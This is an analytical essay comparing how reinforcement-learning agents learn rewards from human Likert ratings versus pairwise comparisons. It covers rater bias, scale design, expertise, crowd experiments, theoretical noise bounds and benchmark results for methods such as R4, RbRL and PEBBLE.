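Car C has the highest raw mean, although two of the three raters ranked it last. Rater 3 decides the outcome because their scores span 6 points from the worst car to the best, while the other raters' scores span only 2. Rater 1's generosity and rater 2's strictness don't affect this ranking, because each shifts every car's score by the same amount.

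Differences in raters' generosity matter when they rate different behaviours. If rater 1 had seen only car C and rater 2 only car A, car C would have scored +1 and car A −1, although both raters prefer A. Fox and Ludvig's participants also saw different cars, because each person's ratings determined which cars they saw next.

Scales with labels only at the ends, like Fox and Ludvig's, leave more of the interpretation to the rater. One participant could reserve −3 for being hit, while another could use it for the worst car so far. The second participant's −3 would change meaning if a worse car appeared. Fox and Ludvig warn that participants may have put neutral behaviour at different points on the scale, so they compare each participant's later ratings with their earlier ones.

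### Standards that change with experience

Comparing a person only with themselves works if their standards stay the same. Health researchers call it *response shift* when people change the standards by which they judge their own condition. For example, after a bad month, a patient may call moderate tiredness "mild". Kharyal and colleagues apply the idea to people who rate agents, citing studies of fatigue and quality of life by Visser and colleagues.

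Suppose a car's typical return rises from 2 to 5 during training. If the return the rater considers neutral also rises from 2 to 5, the average rating stays at 0. A reward model fitted to all the ratings would learn to score the later driving no higher than the earlier driving, so training on its reward would do nothing to preserve the improvement. RbRL is vulnerable to this problem because it uses the same class boundaries for early and late ratings. White and colleagues mention fatigue and lapses of attention as further causes of inconsistency, and leave measuring them to future work.

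In their simulated tests of online learning, Kharyal and colleagues imitate some of this shift in raters' standards. Early in training, when most behaviour is poor, their simulated rater sorts the poor trajectories into fine classes. As the agent improves, the rater merges these classes into one and adds new classes for returns outside the old range. But only the fineness of the sorting changes. The rater never gives a −1 to behaviour it once rated +1, so the tests leave out the kind of shift that would do the most damage.

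### One impression behind several answers

When people rate several qualities of the same thing, a strong overall impression can affect every rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the *halo effect* in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character agreed too closely to be separate judgements. Fox and Ludvig's participants may have shown the same effect when they gave low ratings for speed to cars going the wrong way.

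Agreement between a participant's answers to different questions is a problem when those questions are meant to measure different things. Bosch and colleagues want all their items to measure one thing, the quality of the journey, and late in the study they could cut the questionnaire from eight items to three. Fox and Ludvig need three separate answers because each one sets a different exponent. If a participant dislikes a car's swerving and answers −2 to all three questions, the program changes the rewards for speed and position as well as steering.

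A high correlation between the answers would not prove a halo effect, since a badly trained car may really be bad at everything. A better test would use recorded drives that differ only in speed. If the steering ratings also changed, the participants would not be judging steering separately. Fitting a reward model to one overall rating avoids the problem, but identifying what the rater disliked then requires more varied behaviour.

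### How many points the scale should have

White and colleagues tested scales with two to eight classes on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They ran each setting three times, and one of the researchers gave all the ratings. The agents did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The researchers explain that a rater can easily attach a meaning to each of a few classes but finds it harder to stay consistent with many.

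The explanation is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The rater knew the method and necessarily knew the number of classes, and three runs are too few to separate seven settings reliably. White and colleagues' simulated raters gave conflicting results, with more classes helping a walking robot but harming a four-legged one. Confusion over a long scale can't explain the harm, because the raters were simulated. White and colleagues suggest that the class boundaries caused it. They had divided the largest possible range of returns into equal parts, which could leave some classes almost empty. The best number of classes may also depend on the algorithm, since in simulation R4 stayed stable as the number changed, while RbRL got worse.

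Survey researchers have tested the number of scale points on more people. In a 2000 study, Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant on scales with between 2 and 11 points, and on one with 101. Scales with two to four points were less reliable and distinguished less well between respondents. The results improved up to about seven points, and people's answers became less repeatable above ten. This is consistent with the five to nine points that Schrum and colleagues recommend for robotics. But customers know what a good restaurant is like, whereas someone who has never seen a one-legged robot hop may not be able to distinguish seven levels of quality in its hopping.

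Extra points also add little if people don't use them. A rating on a seven-point scale carries at most 2.8 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. But if a rater chooses one point 70% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other six, each rating carries only about 1.7 bits.

### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example with three raters, this gives every rater the same influence and puts car A first. It needs no extra data, but it assumes that everyone rated an equally good mix of behaviours. If one pedestrian met only dangerous cars and another only careful ones, both sets of ratings would average 0 after standardising. Standardising would also remove the main advantage of ratings over comparisons, which is that a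 rater can call every car unsafe. It also doesn't correct for unequal gaps between points on the scale, because it still treats them as equally spaced numbers.

An ordinal model can instead give each rater separate cut-points. A strict rater then has higher cut-points than a generous one, and a rater who avoids the ends of the scale has outer cut-points that are further apart. This requires more data. A seven-point scale has six cut-points, so Fox and Ludvig's 124 participants would need 744 for each question. A simpler version starts from one common set and lets each rater shift and stretch it, which takes two numbers per person, or 248 in total. Researchers can also assume that raters vary around a common average, which keeps the estimates for people with few ratings close to it. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on Bayesian ordinal regression, which can include this assumption.

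Separate cut-points require the stronger assumption that raters share the same reward function and differ only in how they use the scale. If someone gives every car −2, the model can explain this with high cut-points, but the person may have felt unsafe every time. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is correct.

Researchers can help to separate them by showing everyone the same recorded drives. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues used a similar method in surveys. People in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs. The respondents also rated short descriptions of fictional people. When King and colleagues used these ratings to correct for differences in scale use, the order of the two countries reversed. For the crossing, researchers could show one drive in which the car clearly stops early and another in which it barely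 misses someone. The ratings would show how each participant uses the scale, and repeating the same drives later would show whether the participant's standards had changed.

If every tenth rating goes to a reference drive, the reward model has a tenth fewer ratings to learn from. The method also assumes that everyone perceives the reference in the same way, which may be false if one participant walks slowly and imagines being unable to get out of the way. Participants who recognise a repeated drive may also repeat their earlier rating instead of judging the drive again.

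A designer can prevent some differences between raters by describing the scale points. For example, −3 could be defined as "I had to move to avoid being hit", 0 as "I was unsure whether it would stop" and +3 as "I could see early on that it would let me cross". Participants would no longer have to decide for themselves what the numbers mean, but they would be applying the designer's idea of safety. A car that stops early and then creeps forward might fit the description of +3 and still frighten people.

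Fox and Ludvig periodically return to the plain car, partly as a reference and partly as a fresh start. Unlike a recorded drive, the plain car responds to the participant, so no two encounters are exactly the same. A reset can also distort the next rating, because the plain car may look worse straight after a good car than after a bad one. A researcher could mistake this contrast for a change in the participant's standards. Resets also use up encounters and interrupt any progress towards a car that suits the participant.

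### Adding one person's rating to another's

Economists have long argued about whether one person's satisfaction can be added to another's. Lionel Robbins claimed in 1932 that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Ratings do not settle the argument, because any way of pooling them already assumes an answer. Adding raw ratings assumes that +2 means the same amount of felt safety for everyone, while standardising each person's ratings first assumes that the difference between a typical good drive and a typical bad one matters equally to everyone.

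In the example with three raters, rater 3's wide range could come from a response style or from strong feeling. If rater 3 has poor eyesight and car A is silent, the difference between −3 and +3 may accurately reflect the experience, and standardising would remove information that the designer needs. If rater 3 also gave extreme scores to reference drives that everyone else found unremarkable, a response style would be more likely. But someone who is more easily frightened would give those drives extreme scores too, so reference drives can't fully distinguish the two explanations.

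Pooling ratings works better when people differ in how generous they are than when they want different things. Suppose half of the pedestrians give a brisk car +2 and a slow car −2, because they dislike waiting, and the other half do the opposite. Both cars average 0, so a reward model fitted to the pooled ratings would give them the same reward, even though every pedestrian cares about speed. Correcting for scale use would not help, since both groups use the scale in the same way.

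When raters have different preferences, it makes sense to fit a reward model for each person, or for each group of people with similar preferences. The agent must then know whom it is serving. A household robot can learn its owner's preferences, but a car meets strangers, often several at once, so its designer needs a rule for weighing their preferences. The designer could maximise the average rating, or the rating of whoever feels least safe. The second rule depends even more on raters using the scale in the same way, because the strictest rater could determine the car's behaviour.

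Separate models also need enough ratings from each person. A compromise is to fit one reward model for everyone and add a small adjustment for each rater that grows only as that person's ratings accumulate. To check whether the adjustments help, a researcher can set aside some of each person's ratings and predict them with and without the adjustment. If the adjustment does not improve the predictions, either the raters want much the same thing or they have not given enough ratings to show otherwise.

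## Whether rating needs less expertise than comparing

Fox and Ludvig chose ratings partly because they think more people can give them. They argue that learning from comparisons often requires experts from narrow, highly skilled fields, whereas any pedestrian can say how safe a car seemed. If they are right, using ratings would let ordinary road users, and not only specialists, influence what the agent learns. But researchers have collected comparisons from people without special knowledge since at least 2017, and some think comparisons need less expertise than ratings.

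### Fox and Ludvig's argument

In preference learning, someone usually ranks several ways of doing a task, and the agent learns from the ranking. According to Fox and Ludvig, that person often has to be an expert in the task. Pedestrians aren't experts in driving, but after crossing the road they know whether the car felt safe. A rating requires only this judgement, so pedestrians can guide the reward without knowing how the car should have driven.

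The claim about pedestrians is plausible, because a car that brakes late can frighten someone who doesn't realise that the braking was the cause. Fox and Ludvig point out that participants may be unable to report accurately or consistently what makes them feel safe, and they don't need to report it to give a rating.

However, the argument changes both the form of the question and its subject. Ranking two ways of stitching a wound takes surgical knowledge, but so does rating one of them from 1 to 7. A patient without that knowledge can rate how much a wound hurt, or say which of two wounds hurt more. The expertise needed depends on whether the question is about technique or experience. Similarly, a pedestrian who has crossed in front of two cars needs no more knowledge of driving to say which felt safer than to rate each one separately.

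### Comparisons by people who are not experts

Christiano and colleagues aimed to let non-expert users teach agents. Contractors who knew neither the simulated robots nor the algorithm judged the clips for six of the eight robotics tasks, and one of the researchers judged the other two because time was short. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as error-free simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, but each result with human feedback came from a single run.

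On one task, which involved a walking robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. Some of the useful knowledge therefore came from the instructions. But in the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36, assuming five hours of work at the US minimum wage.

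Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed people pairs of clips of a simulated car changing lanes and asked which better matched their preferred style. Some preferred cautious lane changes and others aggressive ones, so the researchers fitted a separate reward model for each style and retrained the car. In a test with a stationary vehicle blocking the lane, the aggressive version made 49.1% more lane changes within 40 metres of the obstacle than the original car, and the cautious version made 6.7% more beyond 40 metres. Wang and colleagues do not report how many people compared the clips or how much driving experience they had, so the study doesn't establish that complete novices could do it.

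For *CRED* (2026), researchers recruited 25 people on a university campus, who each answered six comparison questions per task about a robot's behaviour. Researchers therefore do not reserve such comparisons for specialists.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, take almost the opposite position to Fox and Ludvig. They cite earlier work to claim that comparisons need little expertise or training and tend to vary less than direct scores, because people don't have to fix an absolute scale. But *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes the greater ease of comparing as something researchers assume, and much of the case on both sides is also assumed.

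### Three kinds of expertise

Some of the disagreement disappears once "expertise" is divided into judging an outcome, knowing what good performance looks like, and designing the reward.

Rating and comparing both require a person to judge outcomes, for example by noticing that a car came frighteningly close or that a robot fell over. There is no obvious reason why one should require more of this ability than the other.

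Knowing what good performance looks like matters more for rating than for comparing. Suppose someone who has never seen a one-legged robot watches it hop twice and fall over. They can easily tell that this is better than falling immediately, but to decide whether it is "good" or "bad", they need to know what such robots can do. If they give it the top rating, "very good", they can't rate ten hops any higher.

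Pedestrians have crossed roads all their lives, so they have a better idea of what to expect from a car than from a hopping robot. But this experience may not transfer to a simulator they control from a keyboard. Fox and Ludvig don't mention showing participants any example drives before they started rating, so the plain car was probably their first point of reference.

Fox and Ludvig alone designed the reward, choosing its terms and the curves applied to them. Participants could only adjust that design.

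Comparisons don't remove the need for design either. Wang and colleagues first trained their car with a reward they wrote themselves, including a penalty of 10 for a collision and 1 for each lane change. Human comparisons then adjusted the style of a car that could already drive. Bewley and Lecue leave less to the designer. Their program uses comparisons to build a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a measurement exceeds a threshold, and gives each branch its own reward. But someone still has to choose which measurements the program can test and how large the tree can grow.

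Users can do some of the design themselves if they understand the parameters. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, one method was a questionnaire in which users chose parameter levels for seven parts of a task. In another, they compared pairs of settings, and covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons. The questionnaire let users set the robot's parameters directly, whereas Fox and Ludvig's participants changed the car's parameters without knowing they existed.

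### Twenty novices rate and compare

White and colleagues tested both forms of feedback on the same 20 participants, who had no prior knowledge of the simulated robots. Seven worked with Cheetah, which had to run to the right as fast as possible, and seven with Swimmer. The other six tried to teach the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip.

Each participant spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. They filled in a questionnaire after each half and had a ten-minute break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The rating task had only two classes, such as "good" and "bad". The agents learned while the participants gave feedback, then continued on their own until they had taken 4 million steps.

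Participants first watched sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour, and they could ask for a practice run. This preparation was sensible, but it gave them some of the knowledge of good performance that rating especially requires, so the study can't show how well people would rate an unfamiliar robot without examples.

Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, which White and colleagues take as a sign that rating is easier. But each comparison involved two clips, so participants judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

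With Cheetah, comparing two clips took more than twice as long as rating one, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to many pairs looking very similar. Practice and the interface may also affect speed. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared pairs about as fast as these novices rated single clips. A seven-point scale would probably slow raters down, since they would have to decide how good or bad a clip was.

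Participants found comparing more demanding and difficult than rating, and felt more insecure and discouraged while doing it. They also felt more successful at the task when rating. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging. White and colleagues give less weight to the question about liking because it is subjective, but the questions about effort and frustration are subjective too. The answers suggest only that rating felt easier, not necessarily that the ratings were better.

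Agents trained on ratings scored higher on the true reward than agents trained on comparisons in Swimmer, and similarly in Cheetah. Hopper's backflip had no true reward, so the researchers watched videos of the best policies. Both methods had taught the robot to do a backflip, and the researchers thought the version trained on ratings was closer to what they wanted. They do not say whether they knew which method had produced each video.

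One Cheetah agent trained on ratings ended with a reward below −10, while every other agent ended above 0 and usually above 20. White and colleagues suggest that poor results with Cheetah may reflect a misunderstanding of the task, so they also present results for the three best participants, among whom ratings consistently did better than comparisons. But leaving out the other participants removes the failures that matter most for the argument about expertise. If rating needs less expertise, it should work even for people who don't fully understand the task, yet the one agent that clearly failed was trained on ratings.

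Six or seven people per robot are enough to detect only large and consistent differences. If each participant were equally likely to do better with either method, all seven Cheetah participants would do better with the same one only 1.6% of the time. At least six of the seven would do so 12.5% of the time, so a six-to-one result would miss the usual 5% threshold. With Hopper's six participants, a result of five to one or more would occur 22% of the time. Either method could therefore have a real advantage with Cheetah despite the similar results. The difference in speed is better supported because ratings were faster with all three robots.

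One of the researchers also gave both kinds of feedback for Cheetah and Swimmer, and the resulting agents did better than the novices' agents under both methods. So expertise seems to help with rating as well as comparing. The results would support Fox and Ludvig's claim only if the gap between experts and novices were smaller for ratings than for comparisons.

With Cheetah, the gap between the researcher and the novices was apparently larger for ratings. Ratings did better than comparisons when the researcher gave the feedback, but only about as well when the novices did. The failed agent explains some of this, because it would have lowered the novices' average for ratings by 4 points or more. The researcher also completed only one run with each method and had helped to develop the rating method. These results don't support Fox and Ludvig's claim, but they are too limited to reject it.

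A better experiment would recruit more experts and novices, have everyone use both methods, and give them no sample videos. It would also have to specify which kind of expertise it is testing, because a driving instructor, a robotics researcher and someone who has watched the simulator for an hour may each have a different advantage.

### Teaching people to compare

Recent work on comparisons suggests that people's answers depend heavily on how researchers prepare and question them. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work tried both the standard pairwise interface and one for comparing groups of behaviours. They gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the group interface. White and colleagues' participants gained less, 61%, by rating instead of comparing, but the people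 and tasks were different. The group interface also produced better agents in seven of ten sessions, though a split at least that uneven would happen 34% of the time by chance.

Explanations can help too. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people answered comparison questions with and without explanations. After ten questions, the learned rewards were significantly better with explanations (p < 0.001). But people's comments suggested a trade-off, because the explanations focused their attention even though they sometimes wanted to balance several objectives.

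The course on regret mentioned earlier was one of several experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Groups of ten people learned to judge a simulated delivery van by its return or by its regret, and both groups' choices moved significantly towards the quantity they had studied. The reward learned from people trained in regret led to better driving than the reward learned from untrained people, but the reward learned from people trained in return led to worse driving.

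The researchers then tested whether the training carried over to a different task, in which people judged a spaceship instead of a van. Training in return still influenced people's choices, but training in regret did not. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that people trained in regret agreed more with the approach but found it harder to stay focused and apply what they had learned. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new task tired people out. Untrained people's choices were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for training to have an effect.

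Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the same task. The statistical tests in these experiments treat each choice as a separate observation, so ten people who make 50 choices each provide 500 observations. One person's choices are probably related, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

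### Whether raters need training

Raters probably need at least as much training as people who compare. Both have to know whether to judge the outcome or the driver's decisions, but raters also have to decide what each point on the scale means. None of these experiments tested whether training improves ratings. White and colleagues offered sample videos and practice runs, a simple form of training, but everyone had access to them, so their effect is unknown.

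How raters should be trained depends on whose standard the reward should reflect. If a researcher wants a robot to do a particular backflip, it makes sense to show raters what a good one looks like. But if a designer wants to know how safe pedestrians feel, the designer shouldn't teach them that a two-metre gap is safe, because their ratings would then partly measure how well they remembered the lesson.

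Training for pedestrians could instead cover the question and the scale without telling them which drives are safe. Before the experiment, participants could practise rating ten cars without feedback. The drivers would range from humans to the worst of the trained policies, so participants would learn what range of behaviour the scale had to cover. The ten encounters would take two to four minutes at 10 to 25 seconds each, plus the time to answer the questions. Participants would also get used to the keyboard before their ratings counted.

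Even this brief preparation isn't possible with a passer-by on a real street. A designer who collects ratings there would have to accept less consistent answers or do more to correct for differences between people.

### What pedestrians can contribute

When people are judging something unfamiliar, rating probably needs more expertise than comparing, because they have to know what counts as good before they can place a single example on a scale. Fox and Ludvig's claim is therefore too broad if it means that rating generally needs less expertise. The best evidence in favour of ratings is that novices gave them faster than comparisons and found them less tiring, but these novices were judging short clips, had only two rating classes to choose from and had already seen examples.

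A narrower claim is much more convincing, that pedestrians who know nothing about driving or reinforcement learning can help shape a car's reward by reporting how safe they felt. They could also do this through comparisons. Ratings work better on a real street because a pedestrian usually meets a particular car only once, but this advantage doesn't depend on how much the pedestrian knows.

Fox and Ludvig suggest using ratings for early, rapid improvements and comparisons of recorded drives for finer adjustments later. The pedestrians who gave the ratings could also watch two recorded drives and choose the one that looks safer, so the later stage would not need experts either. If it did, the pedestrians whose feelings the system is supposed to reflect would no longer make the decision.

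## Ratings and comparisons tested against each other

A designer who can collect only a limited number of answers needs to know whether an agent learns more from ratings or comparisons. A rating can carry more information than a comparison, but people may make more mistakes when rating. Statisticians have worked out which effect is larger under various assumptions, and researchers have trained both agents and language systems on the two kinds of feedback. Most tests with agents used simulated raters that never made mistakes.

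### How much one answer can carry

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. A five-point rating carries at most 2.32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 5. Both maximums require every answer to be equally likely and the rater to make no mistakes.

Raters' uneven use of a scale lowers the maximum information a rating can carry, and predictable answers do the same for comparisons. If one clip in each pair comes from a well-trained car and raters prefer it 90% of the time, the answer carries at most 0.47 bits.

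Rater mistakes reduce the information in each answer. If both answers to a comparison are equally likely, a rater who picks the better clip 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits per answer, and one who picks it 73% of the time provides 0.16. If a rater uses all five points of a scale equally often, but gives the intended rating only 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time, each rating provides 0.55 bits. A rather careless rating can therefore provide as much information as a careful comparison, and it requires one clip instead of two.

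Ratings can capture less detail than comparisons. If a rater sorts 100 clips into five equal classes, 950 of the 4,950 possible pairs fall within a single class, and the ratings don't show which clip in each of those pairs is better. Comparisons can put all 100 clips in order, but this takes at least 525 answers even if the rater never makes a mistake.

The number of bits also doesn't show what the information is about. A comparison can record that one of two good drives was slightly better, but it can't record that, in White and colleagues' words, "they're both bad!" They argue that an agent trained on comparisons may therefore get stuck more easily with mediocre behaviour, because comparisons don't show how far it is from what the user wants. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a reward model fitted to comparisons of bad clips still gives more reward to the less bad ones,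 which points the agent towards improvement. White and colleagues did not test whether agents got stuck more often. Absolute judgements are more clearly useful to the designer, who has to decide when a car drives well enough to stop training.

### Scoring and comparing by the same crowd

If people compared two things by privately scoring each one and picking the higher score, asking for the scores would always be at least as informative as asking for the comparison, because the designer could work out the comparison from the scores. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, the principle that processing data cannot add information to it.

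In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested scoring against comparing in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to either score or compare. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted how many were wrong, treating a tie as half an error. The tasks involving taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those "error" means how often participants disagreed with each other.

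| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
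| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People made fewer errors when comparing items than when scoring them in all seven tasks, so they apparently do not compare by scoring each item first. But the advantage was largest for distances and small for taglines and search results, the two tasks closest to rating an agent's behaviour. Someone may know that Boston is closer to New York than to Chicago without knowing the distances in miles, but a pedestrian asked how safe a car felt doesn't have to estimate a physical quantity.

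Shah and colleagues' crowd workers were also faster at comparing than rating in every task, whereas White and colleagues' novices were faster at rating. These results are compatible because the tasks differed. The crowd workers had to rate with a number, sometimes on a scale from 0 to 100, while the novices only chose between two classes. The novices also had to watch two videos for each comparison, which takes longer than glancing at two photographs. Shah and colleagues report times for whole tasks, not for single answers.

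Fewer errors per answer do not guarantee better estimates, because scores show how far apart two items are and comparisons don't. Shah and colleagues therefore used the answers of five randomly chosen people per method to estimate the true values for three of the tasks, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error than scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, scores gave a slightly smaller error than comparisons (0.350 against 0.358). This last result is better described as a tie, because the results varied by 0.12 to 0.21 from one repetition to the next, although Shah and colleagues count it as a win for scoring.

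The researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the error, so the test left out the main advantage of scores, which is their information about the overall level. They also fitted the scores with a model that assumes everyone uses the scale the same way. A model with separate cut-points for each person might have narrowed the gap.

### When each form should win

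Shah and colleagues also asked how noisy scores have to be before comparisons become the better choice. In their model, each of d items has a true quality. A score is that quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_score. In a comparison, the rater perceives the difference between two qualities plus an error with standard deviation σ_comp, and picks whichever item seems better. The designer collects n answers in total, spread evenly over the items for scores or over all the pairs for comparisons.

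With scores, each item gets n/d of them, so the average squared error in its estimated quality is

d·σ_score² / n

Shah and colleagues prove that the error with comparisons is d·σ_comp²/n times a multiplier, where d is the number of items and n is the number of answers. The errors from ratings and comparisons therefore shrink with n and grow with d at the same rates. If n is large enough, which form is more accurate depends on the noise in a single answer, not on the size of the project.

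The analysis does not determine the multiplier exactly, but places it between 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ depends on how far apart the qualities are relative to the noise and is never more than ¼. Even at κ = ¼, the most favourable case, these bounds guarantee that comparisons do better only if σ_comp is less than about a ninth of σ_score, and that scores do better only if σ_comp is more than about 70 times σ_score. Nearly every realistic case falls between these thresholds, where the bounds do not settle which method is better.

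A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful answer for items of similar quality. One comparison is then as informative as a direct measurement of the difference with an error variance of (π/2)·σ_comp². If there are many items, the multiplier is close to π/4, or 0.79, and comparisons win if

σ_comp < 1.13·σ_score

If a rater compares two clips by privately scoring each one, the comparison contains both scoring errors, so σ_comp is 1.41·σ_score and scores work better. Comparisons work better if seeing the clips side by side removes more than about 36% of the two errors' combined variance. If the designer is limited by how many clips people can watch rather than how many answers they can give, comparisons have to be more accurate still, with σ_comp below 0.80·σ_score.

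Two simplifications have opposite effects, the first favouring ratings and the second favouring comparisons. The model allows a score to be any number, but a real rating is rounded to one of a few points, and raters use those points differently, so σ_score is larger in practice. The calculation also applies only to clips of similar quality. When one clip is obviously better, everyone gives the same answer, so the comparison provides little information about how much better it is.

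Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few ratings and a few comparisons on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing between them. This method doesn't work for how safe a drive felt, because nobody knows the true value. A designer could still show people the same drives twice and check how often they change their answers, which would reveal random errors but not consistent ones.

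### Which clips to compare

Unlike ratings, comparisons must also link the clips to one another. If no chain of comparisons connects two clips, their relative quality is undetermined. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the choice of pairs affects the error. Comparing every clip with every other, or with a single reference clip, gives an error within a constant factor of the best possible. Comparing each clip only with the next one in a line is much worse, because errors accumulate along the chain. Dividing the clips into two groups with only one comparison between them is also much worse. Both disadvantages grow with the number of clips.

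Comparisons can easily leave clips from different stages of an agent's training unconnected. If the rater only compares clips from the same stage, the reward model has little evidence that the late clips are better than the early ones. Ratings connect the stages automatically, provided the rater's standard has not changed. A designer who prefers comparisons could include one recorded reference drive in many of the pairs, which would connect the stages without relying on a stable standard.

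### Biased scores and biased comparisons

The models above assume that errors cancel out on average. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, allow ratings to be systematically distorted. They study a simpler problem than reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward, with no later consequences. In their model, a person's average rating is an increasing function of the true reward, so better actions get higher ratings on average, but the gaps between ratings may not match the gaps in reward.

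Their example is a strict rater whose average rating is the square of the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.03 and makes the two actions much harder to tell apart. In the worst case, the loss from choosing the wrong action falls as the inverse fourth root of the number of ratings, compared with the inverse square root for unbiased comparisons. Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as many ratings but only 4 times as many comparisons. The distortion can also help, because the same rater widens the gap between rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.17, which makes it easier to choose between good actions.

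Ji and colleagues also prove that a cautious algorithm, which marks down actions with few ratings, can keep choosing badly no matter how much data it has. Their proof relies on ratings that occasionally have errors of unlimited size. A rating on a seven-point scale can be wrong by at most six points, so this result matters less for Likert feedback.

Comparisons win in this analysis largely because the model gives them no bias. Ji and colleagues recognise this and repeat the analysis with the same distortion in both forms. For a choice between two actions with average ratings between 0 and 1, they prove that

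(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25·σ²

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer answers whenever σ² is at most 4. This is a very weak condition, since a σ of 2 is twice the length of the whole scale. If someone's ratings vary by one point on a seven-point scale, σ is 1/6, and the theorem says that ratings need less than 1% as many answers as comparisons.

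Such a huge advantage comes from how comparisons are modelled. Ji and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula with rewards between 0 and 1, so even the best possible action beats the worst only 73% of the time, and each comparison provides very little information. The noise in the ratings can be set to any level, but the noise in the comparisons is fixed at a high level, so the theorem does not really compare equally careful raters.

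Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons work well in practice because people make them with less bias and noise than ratings. This is reasonable, but they infer it from the practical success of comparisons, not from the theorem. The crowd experiments directly support part of the conclusion, since comparing was more accurate in all seven tasks.

### Tests with simulated raters

White and colleagues compared RbRL with a comparison-based learner on two simulated robots, Walker and Quadruped. The program calculated each clip's true return and used it to generate error-free answers, 1,000 for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. Both methods selected the clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, and each result was averaged over ten runs.

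RbRL did better than comparisons on Walker with five or six rating classes, and on Quadruped with two or three. No single number of classes gave it a clear advantage on both. A designer would have to choose the number before seeing the results, so RbRL's advantage is smaller in practice than its best settings suggest.

In a larger test on six tasks, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4, their ranking-based method, with RbRL and three methods that learn from comparisons. PEBBLE, from 2021, lets the agent explore before it has any reward and recalculates the rewards of past experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds unlabelled clips and altered copies of labelled ones to the training data. QPA selects clips for comparison that resemble the agent's current behaviour. The table shows average final scores over five runs; higher is better.

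| Task | R4 (ratings) | RbRL (ratings) | PEBBLE (comparisons) | SURF (comparisons) | QPA (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

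R4 had a higher average than all three comparison-based methods on every task, but RbRL, which also learns from ratings, did worse than all three on Walker's walking task and on Cheetah. On several tasks, the gap between the two rating methods was larger than the gap between R4 and QPA, so the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the form of feedback. These results conflict with White and colleagues' success on Walker, perhaps because the number of classes and other settings differed.

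The statistical evidence is weaker than Kharyal and colleagues suggest. Their p-values for the final scores are consistent with about 50 independent observations per method, but each method had only five runs. They probably took ten measurements from each run and treated them as independent. They report a p-value of 0.005 for the comparison between R4 and QPA on Walker's walking task, but with five observations per method it would be roughly 0.4.

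Kharyal and colleagues' tests of the whole learning curve appear to use one value per run. At their threshold of 0.0125, R4 did significantly better in 10 of 18 tests against comparison-based methods. They also claim that R4 learned significantly faster than all four alternatives on three tasks, but their tables support this only for Humanoid.

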